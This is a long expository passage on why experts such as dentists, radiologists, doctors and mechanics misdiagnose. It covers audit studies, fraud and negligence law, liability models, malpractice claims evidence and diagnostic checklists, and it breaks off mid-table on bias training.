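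The 50 dentists who recommended fillings each proposed between one and six, and together they named 13 different teeth. A dentist who merely wanted to sell a filling could have pointed to the real spot of decay, so the variety suggests that at least some of them misread the X-ray or looked at it carelessly.

The researchers also had the man wear a good suit and an expensive watch on half of his visits, and cheap clothes and an old backpack on the other half. On half of the visits in each outfit, he mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice.

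| Recommended a filling | Cheap clothes | Expensive clothes |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the website | 17 of 45 dentists | 9 of 45 dentists |
| Mentioned the website | 12 of 45 dentists | 12 of 45 dentists |

Gottschalk and colleagues argue that diagnostic error cannot be the only cause of the overtreatment, because an X-ray looks the same whatever the patient is wearing. But greed does not explain the top row well either, since we might expect a dentist seeking profit to target the patient who looked richer. One of the advising dentists suggested that an honest dentist may fill a small spot early if she doubts that the patient will come back for check-ups. The researchers doubt that this applies to a man who had just been to a dental hygienist. With 45 visits in each group, chance may also account for part of the difference.

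Dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to overtreat. Those who recommended a filling could offer an appointment after 6 working days on average, compared with 10 for the others. Like the idle garages, they may have been inventing work. Alternatively, dentists who often misread X-rays may have shorter waits because they attract fewer patients. Gottschalk and colleagues think patients are poor judges of such errors, but they do not rule out this explanation.

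Dentists who displayed their price level in the practice, as Swiss rules require, were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. Perhaps dentists who follow one rule tend to follow others, including the treatment guidelines.

A test patient who needs no treatment can reveal only overtreatment, just as a test car with a loose cable reveals mainly unnecessary repairs. To measure undertreatment, the researchers would have had to send someone who needed a filling from one dentist to the next for months without treating him, which would have been unethical.

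### Mistakes in both directions

Hospital records show what happened both to patients who needed treatment and to those who did not. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) used records covering 5.5 million chest X-rays to compare radiologists in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration (summarised in Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*). A patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis was 8.9 percent with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3 percent with one at the 90th.

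Such a difference could just mean that some radiologists are more cautious than others. To see how the study tests this, suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed with pneumonia | 90 | 120 |
| Of those, patients who have it | 80 | 70 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 30 |

The second radiologist diagnoses more patients than the first and also misses more sick ones, so she must be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. If she were equally skilled and only more cautious, she would miss fewer. A wish to sell treatment could lead her to diagnose more patients, but it would not explain why she misses more.

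On average, the real radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more. The comparison depends on radiologists seeing similar patients, because one who got sicker patients would also diagnose more and miss more. Within a hospital and period, patients reached radiologists almost at random, and their characteristics did little to predict who would read their X-rays.

With further assumptions, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu estimate that radiologists treat a missed case as nearly seven times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. A less skilled radiologist who weighs the errors this way is right to diagnose more patients, because she is less sure who is healthy. Differences in skill account for 39 percent of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78 percent of the variation in missed cases.

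"Skill" here includes effort. The better radiologists spent more time on their reports, even though they wrote shorter ones, so some of the weaker radiologists may have been hurrying rather than lacking ability.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for mistakes in doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk from medical records and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. A doctor who disagrees with the algorithm may be right, since she can see things the records leave out, so the researchers checked what happened to the patients afterwards.

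Doctors tested patients the algorithm rated as low risk, and those patients did not benefit. They also failed to test patients it rated as high risk, some of whom later suffered serious harm or died. Differences in testing rates between shifts confirmed both findings.

Paying doctors for each test can explain why they test too many people, but not why they fail to test the people who need it most. Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that doctors misjudge risk. They suggest that doctors assess it too simply and give too much weight to symptoms that stand out, such as chest pain.

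### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Main cause | Evidence that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance or lack of skill | Doctors also fail the test case, or make more mistakes in both directions | Training, better tests |
| Low effort | The same doctors do better where thoroughness pays | Pay that rewards effort |
| Profit | Advice changes when the doctor's gain changes | Removal of the profit |
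| Wrong belief about the patient's wishes | Treatment improves when the patient asks for it | Better communication |

Xue and colleagues estimate that only 24 percent of the unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions came from doctors who did not know that antibiotics were not needed for the illness. They expect little from courses that only teach doctors when to use antibiotics, and warn that after such a course, a doctor who cannot diagnose well may start withholding antibiotics from patients who need them. They favour training in diagnosis, but have not tested whether it would reduce prescribing.

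A trial in rural China gives some reason to doubt their pessimism. Wei (2025) reports that an educational programme for doctors and children's caregivers reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing. It may have worked partly by changing what the caregivers asked for.

Better tests could help doctors who lack the skill to diagnose without them. *Role of diagnostic testing in reducing unnecessary antibiotic use* (2026) finds that in China's Shaanxi province, clinics that had a blood test for inflammation were less likely to prescribe antibiotics for coughs and colds. Those clinics may have differed in other ways, so the test may not be the only reason they prescribed less.

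Rules that make all experts behave alike can do harm if the experts differ in skill. In simulations by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, holding all radiologists to the same standard for diagnosing pneumonia reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased missed cases, which are worse than unnecessary diagnoses. Raising the weakest quarter of radiologists to the skill level of the one just above them reduced both kinds of error.

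Removing the profit motive may deter fraud, but it does not prevent misdiagnosis. China's reforms stopped health facilities from adding a markup of about 15 percent to drug prices, yet the overuse of antibiotics continued. *Antibiotic Prescription Patterns for Acute Respiratory Infections in Rural Primary Healthcare Settings*, a study in Guangdong province, found that 46 percent of antibiotic prescriptions for these infections also included an antiviral drug. Doctors probably combined the drugs because they could not tell whether bacteria or a virus had caused the infection. However, the reform was not a clean test of removing the profit motive, because clinics could still charge for giving injections.

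Similarly, if doctors misjudge who is at risk of a heart attack, paying them less for each test to save money may lead them to skip useful tests along with wasteful ones.

Low effort is the hardest cause to fix without making another one worse. More training would do little to improve the care given by doctors in Delhi who already knew how to test for tuberculosis, and a flat salary pays them the same whether or not they test. Private fees seem to make doctors more thorough, but they also give them a reason to sell unnecessary treatment. In the 2015 version of their study, Das and colleagues argue that the extra effort may be worth the unnecessary treatment where public doctors make little effort.

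## Negligence and the honest mistake

The threat of having to compensate clients might give an expert a reason to be careful when her pay does not. The law treats a lie and a careless mistake as separate wrongs. An expert commits fraud if she gives advice she does not believe, but she may be liable for negligence if she believes her advice and took too little care in reaching it, even if she meant well.

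### What counts as fraud

The leading English case is Derry v Peek, which the House of Lords decided in 1889. A tramway company in Plymouth told investors it had the right to run its trams by steam, but it still needed the consent of the Board of Trade. The directors had assumed this was a formality, but the Board refused and the company failed. An investor sued the directors for deceit and lost, because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

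Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. A false statement that the speaker believes on poor grounds is therefore not fraudulent, but the poorer the grounds, the more readily a court may conclude that the speaker did not believe it.

Recklessness in this sense is narrower than in everyday speech. A mechanic who reads a fault code, skips the test drive and sincerely concludes that the control unit has failed is careless but not reckless. If she has no idea what is wrong and names the control unit just to get the owner out of the workshop, she commits fraud if the diagnosis is false. She also commits fraud if she skipped the test drive but says she made it.

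Negligence has different conditions. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) list four things a patient must prove against a doctor: that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it by falling short of professional standards, that the breach caused his injury, and that a court can award damages for that injury. The patient does not have to prove bad intent, and the doctor cannot defend herself by showing that she meant well. An English court settled the question of good intent in 1837, in Vaughan v Menlove. A farmer's haystack had caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages, and he argued that he had used his own best judgement. The court held him instead to the care of an ordinary prudent person.

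Here is how the four mechanics from the start of this report would fare.

| Mechanic | Fraud? | Negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the loose plug and lies about it | Yes | Yes, as well |
| Skips the test drive and believes the fault code | No | Yes, if a reasonable mechanic would have made the drive |
| Makes the drive but misreads the trace | No | Yes, if a competent mechanic would have read it correctly |
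| Does everything well and gets a misleading reading | No | No |

The law of negligence therefore covers shirking and lack of skill, which equal markups do not address. But negligence is hard to prove, because the owner has to show that the drive would have revealed the plug. Hardly any owner would sue anyway, since he could recover at most the few units of money he overpaid.

### How much care is reasonable

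An American judge, Learned Hand, gave the best-known answer in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner should have kept someone on board if the burden of doing so, B, was less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Failing to take a precaution is negligent, on this view, if

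**B < P × L.**

Suppose 100 cars arrive with the same fault code, and 20 have only a loose plug. An owner who gets an unneeded control unit pays 7 instead of 3 and so loses 4. A test drive costs the mechanic 0.5 per car and reveals 16 of the 20 loose plugs, which cuts the average loss per car from 0.8 (0.2 × 4) to 0.16 (0.04 × 4). The drive saves 0.64 per car and costs 0.5, so skipping it is negligent.

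The P in the formula must be the risk that the precaution removes, not the whole risk of being wrong. If the drive revealed only ten of the twenty loose plugs, it would save 0.4 and a reasonable mechanic could skip it, as she could if loose plugs were half as common. The unlucky owner would then have no claim, even though an hour's drive might have saved him money, because the court has to judge her decision by what she could have known when she made it. When preventing an honest mistake would cost more than the expected harm it avoids, the formula leaves the loss with the client.

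In Bester and Dahm's example, no contract could get the expert to make a diagnosis that cost between 0.6 and 1.6, even though it was worth making. Under the Hand formula, an expert who skipped it would be negligent. But liability can induce that diagnosis only if a court can find out afterwards what the expert did and what happened to the client. Courts also rarely have figures for the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L), so judges and juries estimate them roughly or ask what other experts do.

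### When the whole profession makes the same mistake

Judging an expert by what other experts do is easier than estimating probabilities, and it protects her from a jury that doesn't understand her work. But this standard fails if the other experts are wrong too. If every mechanic trusts the fault code and none takes the car for a drive, none of them is negligent by the standard of custom, even though the drive is worth its cost.

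English courts at first judged doctors almost entirely by the custom of their profession. In Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a psychiatric patient broke bones in his hips during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctor had neither given him a muscle relaxant nor restrained him, and doctors disagreed about whether either was wise. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

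The House of Lords qualified this in Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), holding that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, for instance because the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. The judges added that this would seldom happen. In that case, a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when a nurse called her. The doctor said she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come. The medical experts disagreed about whether that would have been reasonable, and the boy's family lost.

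American courts had gone further much earlier, though not for doctors. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. With working radios, the crews would have heard the forecast and sought shelter, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand, who also wrote this judgment, held the owners liable. He reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device, so industry custom cannot settle what is reasonable.

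Helling v. Carey (1974) applied that reasoning to medicine. A woman in Washington state had seen the same eye doctors for years before they tested the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma. By then she was 32 and had lost much of her sight. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The state's supreme court held that the test was so cheap and harmless that leaving it out was negligent, regardless of the profession's usual practice.

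The costs and benefits are closer than that suggests. If a test cost 5 dollars and found one case in 25,000 patients, finding that case would cost 125,000 dollars. That may be a good price for someone's sight, but false alarms would add to it. If one healthy patient in a hundred had a false alarm that cost 50 dollars to investigate, the total would rise to 137,500 dollars, and some patients would spend a week worrying needlessly. A judge who overrules a profession needs to get this kind of calculation right, and doctors have more practice at it.

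The following year, the Washington legislature passed a law that many people took as a reversal of Helling. In 1979 the state's supreme court held that the Helling rule had survived, partly because the law referred to the skill and care doctors possess rather than to what they practise.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, has since moved in a similar direction. In May 2024 its members approved its first restatement devoted to medical malpractice, which courts are free to adopt or ignore (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2024). The central provision, quoted by the Healthcare Perspectives Blog, defines reasonable care as what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, calls this a fundamental shift,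 because the Institute had previously let doctors' customary practices define the standard. Under the new version, custom is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* adds that juries can sometimes override custom that falls short of contemporary standards, and that the restatement gives weight to evidence-based practice guidelines, although their quality varies.

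How much this changes depends on why the profession is wrong. Many of the doctors in Delhi knew that signs of tuberculosis call for an X-ray or a sputum test and did not order one. If custom sets the standard, a doctor there could defend herself by showing that her colleagues did the same. If the standard is what her colleagues regard as competent, their answers in the test case would count against her. But if they all sincerely believed that no test was necessary, she would meet that standard too. Only a court willing to decide the question for itself, as in Helling, could then find her negligent. It would need evidence that she and her colleagues ought to have known better.

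### Paying for every mistake

The alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which the expert pays for a wrong answer whether or not she was careless. All four mechanics in the table above would have to compensate the owner. Courts apply strict liability to defective products and some dangerous activities but seldom to professional advice.

This comparison of the two rules uses the same hundred cars and assumes that every wronged owner claims and every court gets the facts right. An able mechanic who makes the test drive finds 16 of the 20 loose plugs. A weak one finds only eight, because she misreads the trace for the rest. The table shows the total each would pay for test drives and compensation.

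| Mechanic's choice | Cost under negligence | Cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Able, makes the drive | 50 | 66 |
| Able, skips the drive | 64 | 80 |
| Weak, makes the drive | 82 | 98 |
| Weak, skips the drive | 64 | 80 |

An able mechanic who makes the drive spends 50 on a hundred drives. She owes nothing under negligence for the four plugs she misses, but under strict liability she pays 4 for each. If she skips the drive, under negligence she pays for only 16 of her 20 mistakes, because she would have made the other four even with the drive. The weak mechanic who makes the drive is liable in negligence for the eight plugs she misses that a competent mechanic would have found.

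Under either rule, the able mechanic saves 14 by making the drive. Strict liability costs her 16 more than negligence whether or not she makes it. She will probably add that 16 to her prices, so that all owners share the cost of bad luck, whereas under negligence the four unlucky owners bear it themselves.

The weak mechanic saves 18 under either rule by not making the drive. That is sensible, since her drives would cost 50 and prevent losses of only 32, but all twenty owners with a loose plug then get a control unit they don't need. She still can't read the trace correctly, even though the threat of damages gives her a good reason to.

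Over a longer period, the threat of liability can help. The weak mechanic's cheapest option costs her 14 more per hundred cars than the able mechanic pays, so she gains from any training that costs less than that. She could also send these cars to a better garage or give up this kind of work. In Liu and colleagues' model, nobody profited from becoming more skilled because clients couldn't see the difference. Liability can supply the missing reward. *Efficient Liability in Expert Markets* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) cites work by Arlen and MacLeod on how to set liability when doctors can invest in expertise.

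Strict liability has a clear advantage when a whole profession is wrong. A mechanic who has to pay for every unnecessary control unit gains by discovering that the fault code is misleading, even if all her competitors trust it. A court also does not have to decide how much care was reasonable, but it still has to decide whether the treatment was wrong, which is often just as hard in medicine. If clients can usually prove undertreatment but not overtreatment, an unsure expert can escape liability by giving everyone the major treatment, as in the laboratory market with noisy diagnoses.

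### Setting the right penalty

Chen and colleagues work out how large the payments should be when the client can prove a mistake only some of the time. In their model the expert pays a fixed sum for a proven wrong treatment, however careful she was. This is a form of strict liability, although they present the results as relevant to malpractice law. Sometimes the expert recognises the problem as soon as she sees the client. Otherwise she can pay for a perfect diagnosis, guess, or turn the client away. The cost of a diagnosis varies from case to case, and only the expert knows it.

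In their numerical example, half of the clients have a minor problem. The minor treatment costs the expert 10 and the major one 30. Undertreatment harms the client by 120, and he can prove it 90 percent of the time. Overtreatment harms him by 30, and he can prove it 20 percent of the time. An expert who has to guess does the least damage by giving the major treatment. She will be wrong half the time, and each mistake wastes 20 in treatment costs and does 30 in harm, so the average loss is 25 per client. A diagnosis avoids that loss, so it is worth making if it costs no more than 25.

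Suppose the expert earns a markup of 25 on either treatment and must pay 250 for proven overtreatment and about 56 for proven undertreatment. Given the chance that a mistake is proven, either kind costs her 50 on average. The table shows her expected profit when she does not recognise the problem at once.

| Expert's choice | Profit without liability | Profit with liability |
|---|---|---|
| Major treatment without a diagnosis | 25 | 0 |
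| Minor treatment without a diagnosis | 25 | 0 |
| Diagnosis, then the right treatment | 25 minus its cost | 25 minus its cost |

Without liability, she never pays for a diagnosis, the familiar problem with equal markups. Liability leads her to diagnose whenever the cost is below 25, as she should.

The payments also make it easier to keep the expert honest. If she knows what the client needs, she would lose 50 on average by providing the other treatment, so she stays honest as long as the markups differ by no more than 50. Getting her to make an effort requires more precise payments, because they have to match what a diagnosis is worth.

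The penalty of 250 for overtreatment is far more than the client's loss. It must be five times the 50 in harm and waste that overtreatment causes, because only one case in five is ever proven. Chen and colleagues point out that the best penalty may therefore look punitive even though nobody has acted maliciously.

Price competition can upset this arrangement. Clients pay the markup of 25 on every visit, even when the expert knows the answer at once and makes no extra effort. If that happens in four cases out of five, competing experts will attract clients by selling the minor treatment at cost. The average markup falls to 12.5, and an expert who is unsure will diagnose only if doing so costs less than 12.5. Clients prefer this because they save more on the price than they lose from the extra mistakes.

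A badly chosen penalty can have a much worse effect. In one version of the example, the expert pays 500 for proven overtreatment and nothing for undertreatment. When experts recognise only one problem in five immediately, this penalty produces the best possible result, even with price competition. But when they recognise four in five, it leads them to sell both treatments at cost. None of them then pays for a diagnosis, and the unsure ones give everyone the minor treatment. Treatment, diagnosis and harm together come to 30 per client, compared with 24.7 at best. Cutting the penalty to 128 would reduce the total to 24.9, because unsure experts would go back to the less harmful guess.

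A regulator could avoid the problem by setting minimum prices, which in the first version would be 35 for the minor treatment and 55 for the major one. It could instead forbid experts to turn clients away after seeing them, a rule that often applies to hospitals in an emergency.

Chen and colleagues warn that liability insurance weakens the expert's reason to diagnose, because the insurer pays for her mistakes. American doctors nearly always have this insurance, and their premiums seldom depend on their own record.

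### How many careless mistakes lead to a payment

All these calculations depend on how often a wronged client brings a claim and wins. The best-known evidence on claims comes from a study of hospital patients in New York in 1984. Reviewers searched about 30,000 randomly chosen records for injuries caused by medical care. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* reports that they found injuries in 3.7 percent of hospital stays and attributed 27.6 percent of those injuries to negligence, or about one negligent injury per hundred stays.

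Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*, matched the records to malpractice claims across the state. Eight of the 280 patients with negligent injuries had filed a claim, a rate of 1.5 percent after adjusting for how the sample was drawn.

Statewide, there were an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or about one claim for every eight injuries. This ratio overstates how often negligent injuries led to claims, because the injured patients and the claimants were mostly different people. Most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries.

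Patients may be least likely to discover diagnostic mistakes, the kind that matters most here, because a patient whose doctor missed a disease may see only that he got sicker. *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, 1991) reports that reviewers in the same study blamed negligence for 75 percent of diagnostic mishaps but only 17 percent of injuries during surgery. Hindsight may have inflated the first figure, because a diagnosis looks more obvious to someone who already knows the answer.

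Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) studied the outcomes of claims that people do bring in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*. Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers and judged whether an error had caused the injury.

| Reviewers' judgement | Claims | Share that led to a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 889 | 73% |
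| Injury without error | 515 | 28% |
| No injury | 37 | 16% |

73 percent of claims ended as the reviewers thought they should. In 16 percent, the reviewers found an error but the claimant received no payment, and in 10 percent, insurers paid although the reviewers found no error. Payments without an error averaged about $313,000, compared with $522,000 when there was one.

"Error" in this study does not mean legal negligence, and the reviewers could see how each case had ended, which may have influenced them. They also found diagnosis hardest to judge. When a second reviewer read the same file, agreement on whether an error had occurred scored 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two doctors with the full file and no stake in the result often disagree about whether a diagnosis was an error, a jury listening to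 paid experts is unlikely to judge it more reliably.

Claims ended an average of five years after the injury, and administration, lawyers and experts cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

Taken together, the two studies allow a rough estimate. If 1.5 percent of negligent injuries lead to a claim and 73 percent of justified claims lead to a payment, a careless doctor pays for about one negligent injury in ninety. For her expected payment to equal the harm, a court would have to award ninety times the patient's loss. The studies cover different places and periods, so the true rate could be quite different, but it would have to be many times higher for damages to make doctors bear the full cost of their mistakes.

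The number of paid malpractice claims against American doctors fell by 75 percent in 20 years, according to a review by Studdert and Hall quoted in gutsandgrowth's *Fewer Malpractice Cases Per National Practioner Data Bank* (2022). Changes in the law may explain part of the fall, and greater openness about errors may have made patients less inclined to sue.

Doctors nevertheless worry about lawsuits. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite a survey in which 31 percent had been sued at some point in their careers. A lawsuit takes up time and can damage a doctor's reputation even if her insurer pays or she wins. So liability may affect her behaviour more than the expected payment alone would, though it will not necessarily make her diagnoses more accurate.

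### Defensive care

A doctor who fears a lawsuit can protect herself with tests and treatments she would otherwise think unnecessary. To find out how common this is, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used an unusual rule in the US military that barred active-duty service members from suing over negligent care at a military hospital. Their families could sue over care at the same hospital, and everyone could sue over care at a civilian one. When a military base closed its hospital, its patients had to go elsewhere, which changed the legal position for service members but not for their families.

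Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, they say much of the reduction seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests.

If patients do just as well without the extra tests, those tests were probably not the diagnostic effort that clients need. A court can see from the record whether a doctor ordered a scan, but it has a much harder time seeing whether she listened to the patient or thought about the result. Fear of liability may therefore lead her to do more of what she can later prove. However, 5 percent is modest, and service members are mostly young and healthy, so the harm from a few missed diagnoses might be too small to measure among them.

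Many American states have limited what juries can award for pain and suffering, which reduces the threat of liability. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on such reforms. They conclude that these limits generally reduced the quantity of care, apart from diagnostic tests and obstetrics, without making patients worse off. The results for diagnostic tests were mixed, even though unnecessary testing is the standard example of defensive medicine.

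Their review also includes studies that point the other way. Zabinski and Black found more non-fatal safety incidents in hospitals after states limited awards, and Cotet found more deaths from medical and surgical complications. Many of the other studies simply failed to find an effect, which may mean that there was none or that the data were too noisy to reveal it. (The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from such limits, funded the review.)

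### Can liability improve care?

Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, found little sign that a greater risk of liability improves care. Most of the 37 studies they reviewed found no association between the two. An editorial in the same issue of the journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objected that the review had pooled very different kinds of study, including some of minor legal changes, which might have hidden a real effect. It also noted that doctors tend to understand the law poorly and to respond little to actual differences in their risk of being sued.

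The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from changes in what the law expects of doctors rather than in the damages they pay. American courts used to compare a doctor with others in the same area. If all the doctors in a town made the same mistake, none was negligent. Over several decades, most states replaced this rule with a national standard, so a local practice could become negligent because doctors elsewhere did better.

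Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, compared states before and after the change. Care improved in states where it had been worse than the national average. The estimates in Frakes and Jena's 2015 draft, converted from logarithms, imply that avoidable hospital admissions fell by about 42 percent, injuries to mothers during childbirth and preventable complications of delivery by about a third each, and hospital deaths from selected conditions by about 7 percent. Care could have worsened under the new rule in states where it had been better than average, but Frakes and Jena found no evidence that it did.

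These effects are surprisingly large for a legal rule that few patients invoke. The states did not change their rules at random, so something else may have improved care at the same time. When Frakes and Jena allowed each state to follow its own trend, the results for deaths and childbirth injuries were no longer statistically significant, but the other two still were.

In the same study, limits on awards for pain and suffering had no measurable effect on quality. Frakes and Jena suggest this is because courts were judging doctors by custom. Most doctors follow custom anyway, so a smaller penalty for departing from it gives them little reason to change. If Frakes and Jena are right, the many studies of award limits are of little use in predicting what would happen if courts demanded better care than the profession usually provides.

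Lawsuits could also reduce mistakes by bringing them to light. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* describes interviews in which hospital risk managers said they learned from claims, even though claims are a weak and often misleading guide to the quality of care. The risk managers may have overestimated the claims' usefulness. Many patient-safety advocates believe instead that fear of lawsuits makes doctors and nurses hide their mistakes. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, call this view the conventional wisdom and dispute it. An expert who sincerely believes a wrong diagnosis has nothing to hide until someone discovers the mistake, and she sometimes first learns of it from a claim.

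## Checklists, diagnostic time-outs and training against bias

Pay and liability can give an expert a reason to get the diagnosis right. Hospitals and medical schools also use tools meant to improve a doctor's reasoning without changing her incentives. These tools suit honest errors, because a doctor who sincerely believes a wrong diagnosis would usually want to correct it if something made her look again.

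A differential diagnosis is the set of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms. Most of the tools either add illnesses to that set or prevent premature closure, which is settling on one illness too early.

| Tool | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Differential-diagnosis checklist | Reads a list of possible causes of the patient's main symptom and considers each one |
| Checklist of reasoning steps | Answers general questions that apply to any illness, such as whether she has considered alternatives |
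| Diagnostic time-out | Stops before acting on the diagnosis and asks what else could explain the findings |
| Structured reflection | Writes down the findings, marks those that do not fit her diagnosis, tests other diagnoses against the same findings, and changes her mind if one fits better |
| Training against bias | Learns to recognise common errors of judgement and practises countering them on example cases |

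A time-out needs something to trigger it. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults* proposes using specific events as triggers rather than set times. For instance, if a patient's asthma treatment does not work, the doctor should ask whether the patient has asthma before adding another drug. The article describes general awareness of bias as a weak safeguard, because biases operate when the doctor believes the diagnosis is settled.

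### Chest pain that looks like indigestion

A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with burning pain behind his breastbone. It began after a heavy dinner, he has had heartburn for years, and an antacid has helped a little. The doctor thinks it is indigestion.

Indigestion is a sensible first guess. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients with this story, 960 have indigestion or something equally harmless, 30 are having a heart attack and 10 have another dangerous condition. A doctor who always says "indigestion" will nearly always be right, but she will send home 40 people who are in danger.

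This doctor has a checklist for chest pain. For each illness on it, she asks what she would expect to find and whether she has looked.

| Possible cause | What she checks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Sweating, pain in the arm or jaw, a heart tracing, a blood test for damaged heart muscle | He was sweating and his jaw aches; the tracing and the first blood test are normal |
| Tear in the aorta | Sudden, tearing pain; different blood pressure in each arm | Neither |
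| Blood clot in the lung | Recent surgery, a swollen leg, low oxygen | None of these |
| Collapsed lung | Breath sounds, chest X-ray | Both normal |
| Indigestion | Heartburn in the past, a recent meal, relief from an antacid | All present |

Indigestion still fits, but the first row now has two findings that indigestion does not explain well. The patient had not mentioned the sweating or the jaw because nobody had asked. His relief after the antacid proves little, since heart attack pain can also ease after one. The tracing and the blood test can both be normal early in a heart attack, so she keeps him for a second blood test a few hours later, which shows damage to his heart muscle.

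The doctor already knew that a heart attack can feel like indigestion, so the checklist only prompted her to ask about it. A doctor who did not know that early tests can be normal might have crossed out the first row and sent him home, feeling more confident than before. If he had torn his gullet, which is not on this list, she could have worked through every row without thinking of it.

### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

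Researchers disagree about which kind of failure is more common. The emergency physician Pat Croskerry stresses bias. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking, and on this view many errors occur when intuition supplies an answer and analysis fails to check it. Croskerry has catalogued 32 biases that may affect a diagnosis (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*). His remedy is the cognitive forcing strategy, in which a doctor learns to notice when a bias is likely and deliberately takes a step to counter it.

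The education researcher Geoff Norman and several colleagues attribute diagnostic errors more to missing knowledge than to bias. They argue that slow thinking also leads to errors, and that a doctor who cannot tell two similar illnesses apart will not learn the difference by pausing.

If bias is the main cause of diagnostic errors, doctors who learn to recognise biases and slow down should make fewer mistakes with any illness, and extra knowledge should not help much. If missing knowledge is the main cause, general warnings should do little, while experience and reminders about particular illnesses should help.

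Reviews of past mistakes seem to support Croskerry. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* cites an investigation that attributed only about 3 percent of 100 diagnostic errors to gaps in knowledge. But reviewers are poor at identifying biases after the event. When Zwaan and colleagues asked specialists in diagnostic error to look for biases in the same case histories, the specialists hardly agreed. They also found about twice as many biases when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, even though the doctor's reasoning was the same.

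Experiments provide better evidence that bias exists. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues, 2014), 38 hospital doctors in training read a Wikipedia entry about one disease. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that superficially resembled that disease, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they had not read about. Reading the entry gave the doctors no evidence about these patients, so it should not have affected their answers.

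In other experiments, it is harder to tell whether the doctor reasoned badly. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a striking but misleading detail. A patient with liver disease, for example, had once had prostate cancer. Students scored 27 percent without such a detail, 17 percent when it came at the end of the case, and 11 percent when it came at the beginning. When it came first, they also read the case slightly faster, at 0.44 seconds per word instead of 0.49. Al Essa and colleagues interpret this as premature closure, although they accept that the students may instead have read on only to confirm their first idea.

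Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, replies that students who follow a misleading clue may be reasoning correctly. Previous cancer does make a return of the cancer more likely, just as years of heartburn make indigestion more likely, and a computer program that calculated the probabilities would also shift towards the wrong answer. The clue's position in the case would not change the program's answer, so it would be better evidence of bias if position changed the students' answers. In this experiment, however, the difference between 17 and 11 percent could be due to chance. The students had also been told to work quickly and reminded that first impressions are often correct.

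The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Al Essa and colleagues themselves emphasise lack of knowledge, citing earlier work in which misleading details did not fool doctors who knew which findings distinguish similar diseases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic error to a similar degree. Even when a bias causes the mistake, knowing more about the illness may be the best protection.

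### Training doctors to notice their biases

Sherbino and colleagues, including Norman, tested Croskerry's remedy on 191 final-year medical students in Canada. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 of them learned about and practised countering two biases: the tendency to stop searching after finding one problem, and the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The other 46 had that time for private study. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed test cases in an exam.

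| Test cases | Result | Trained | Untrained |
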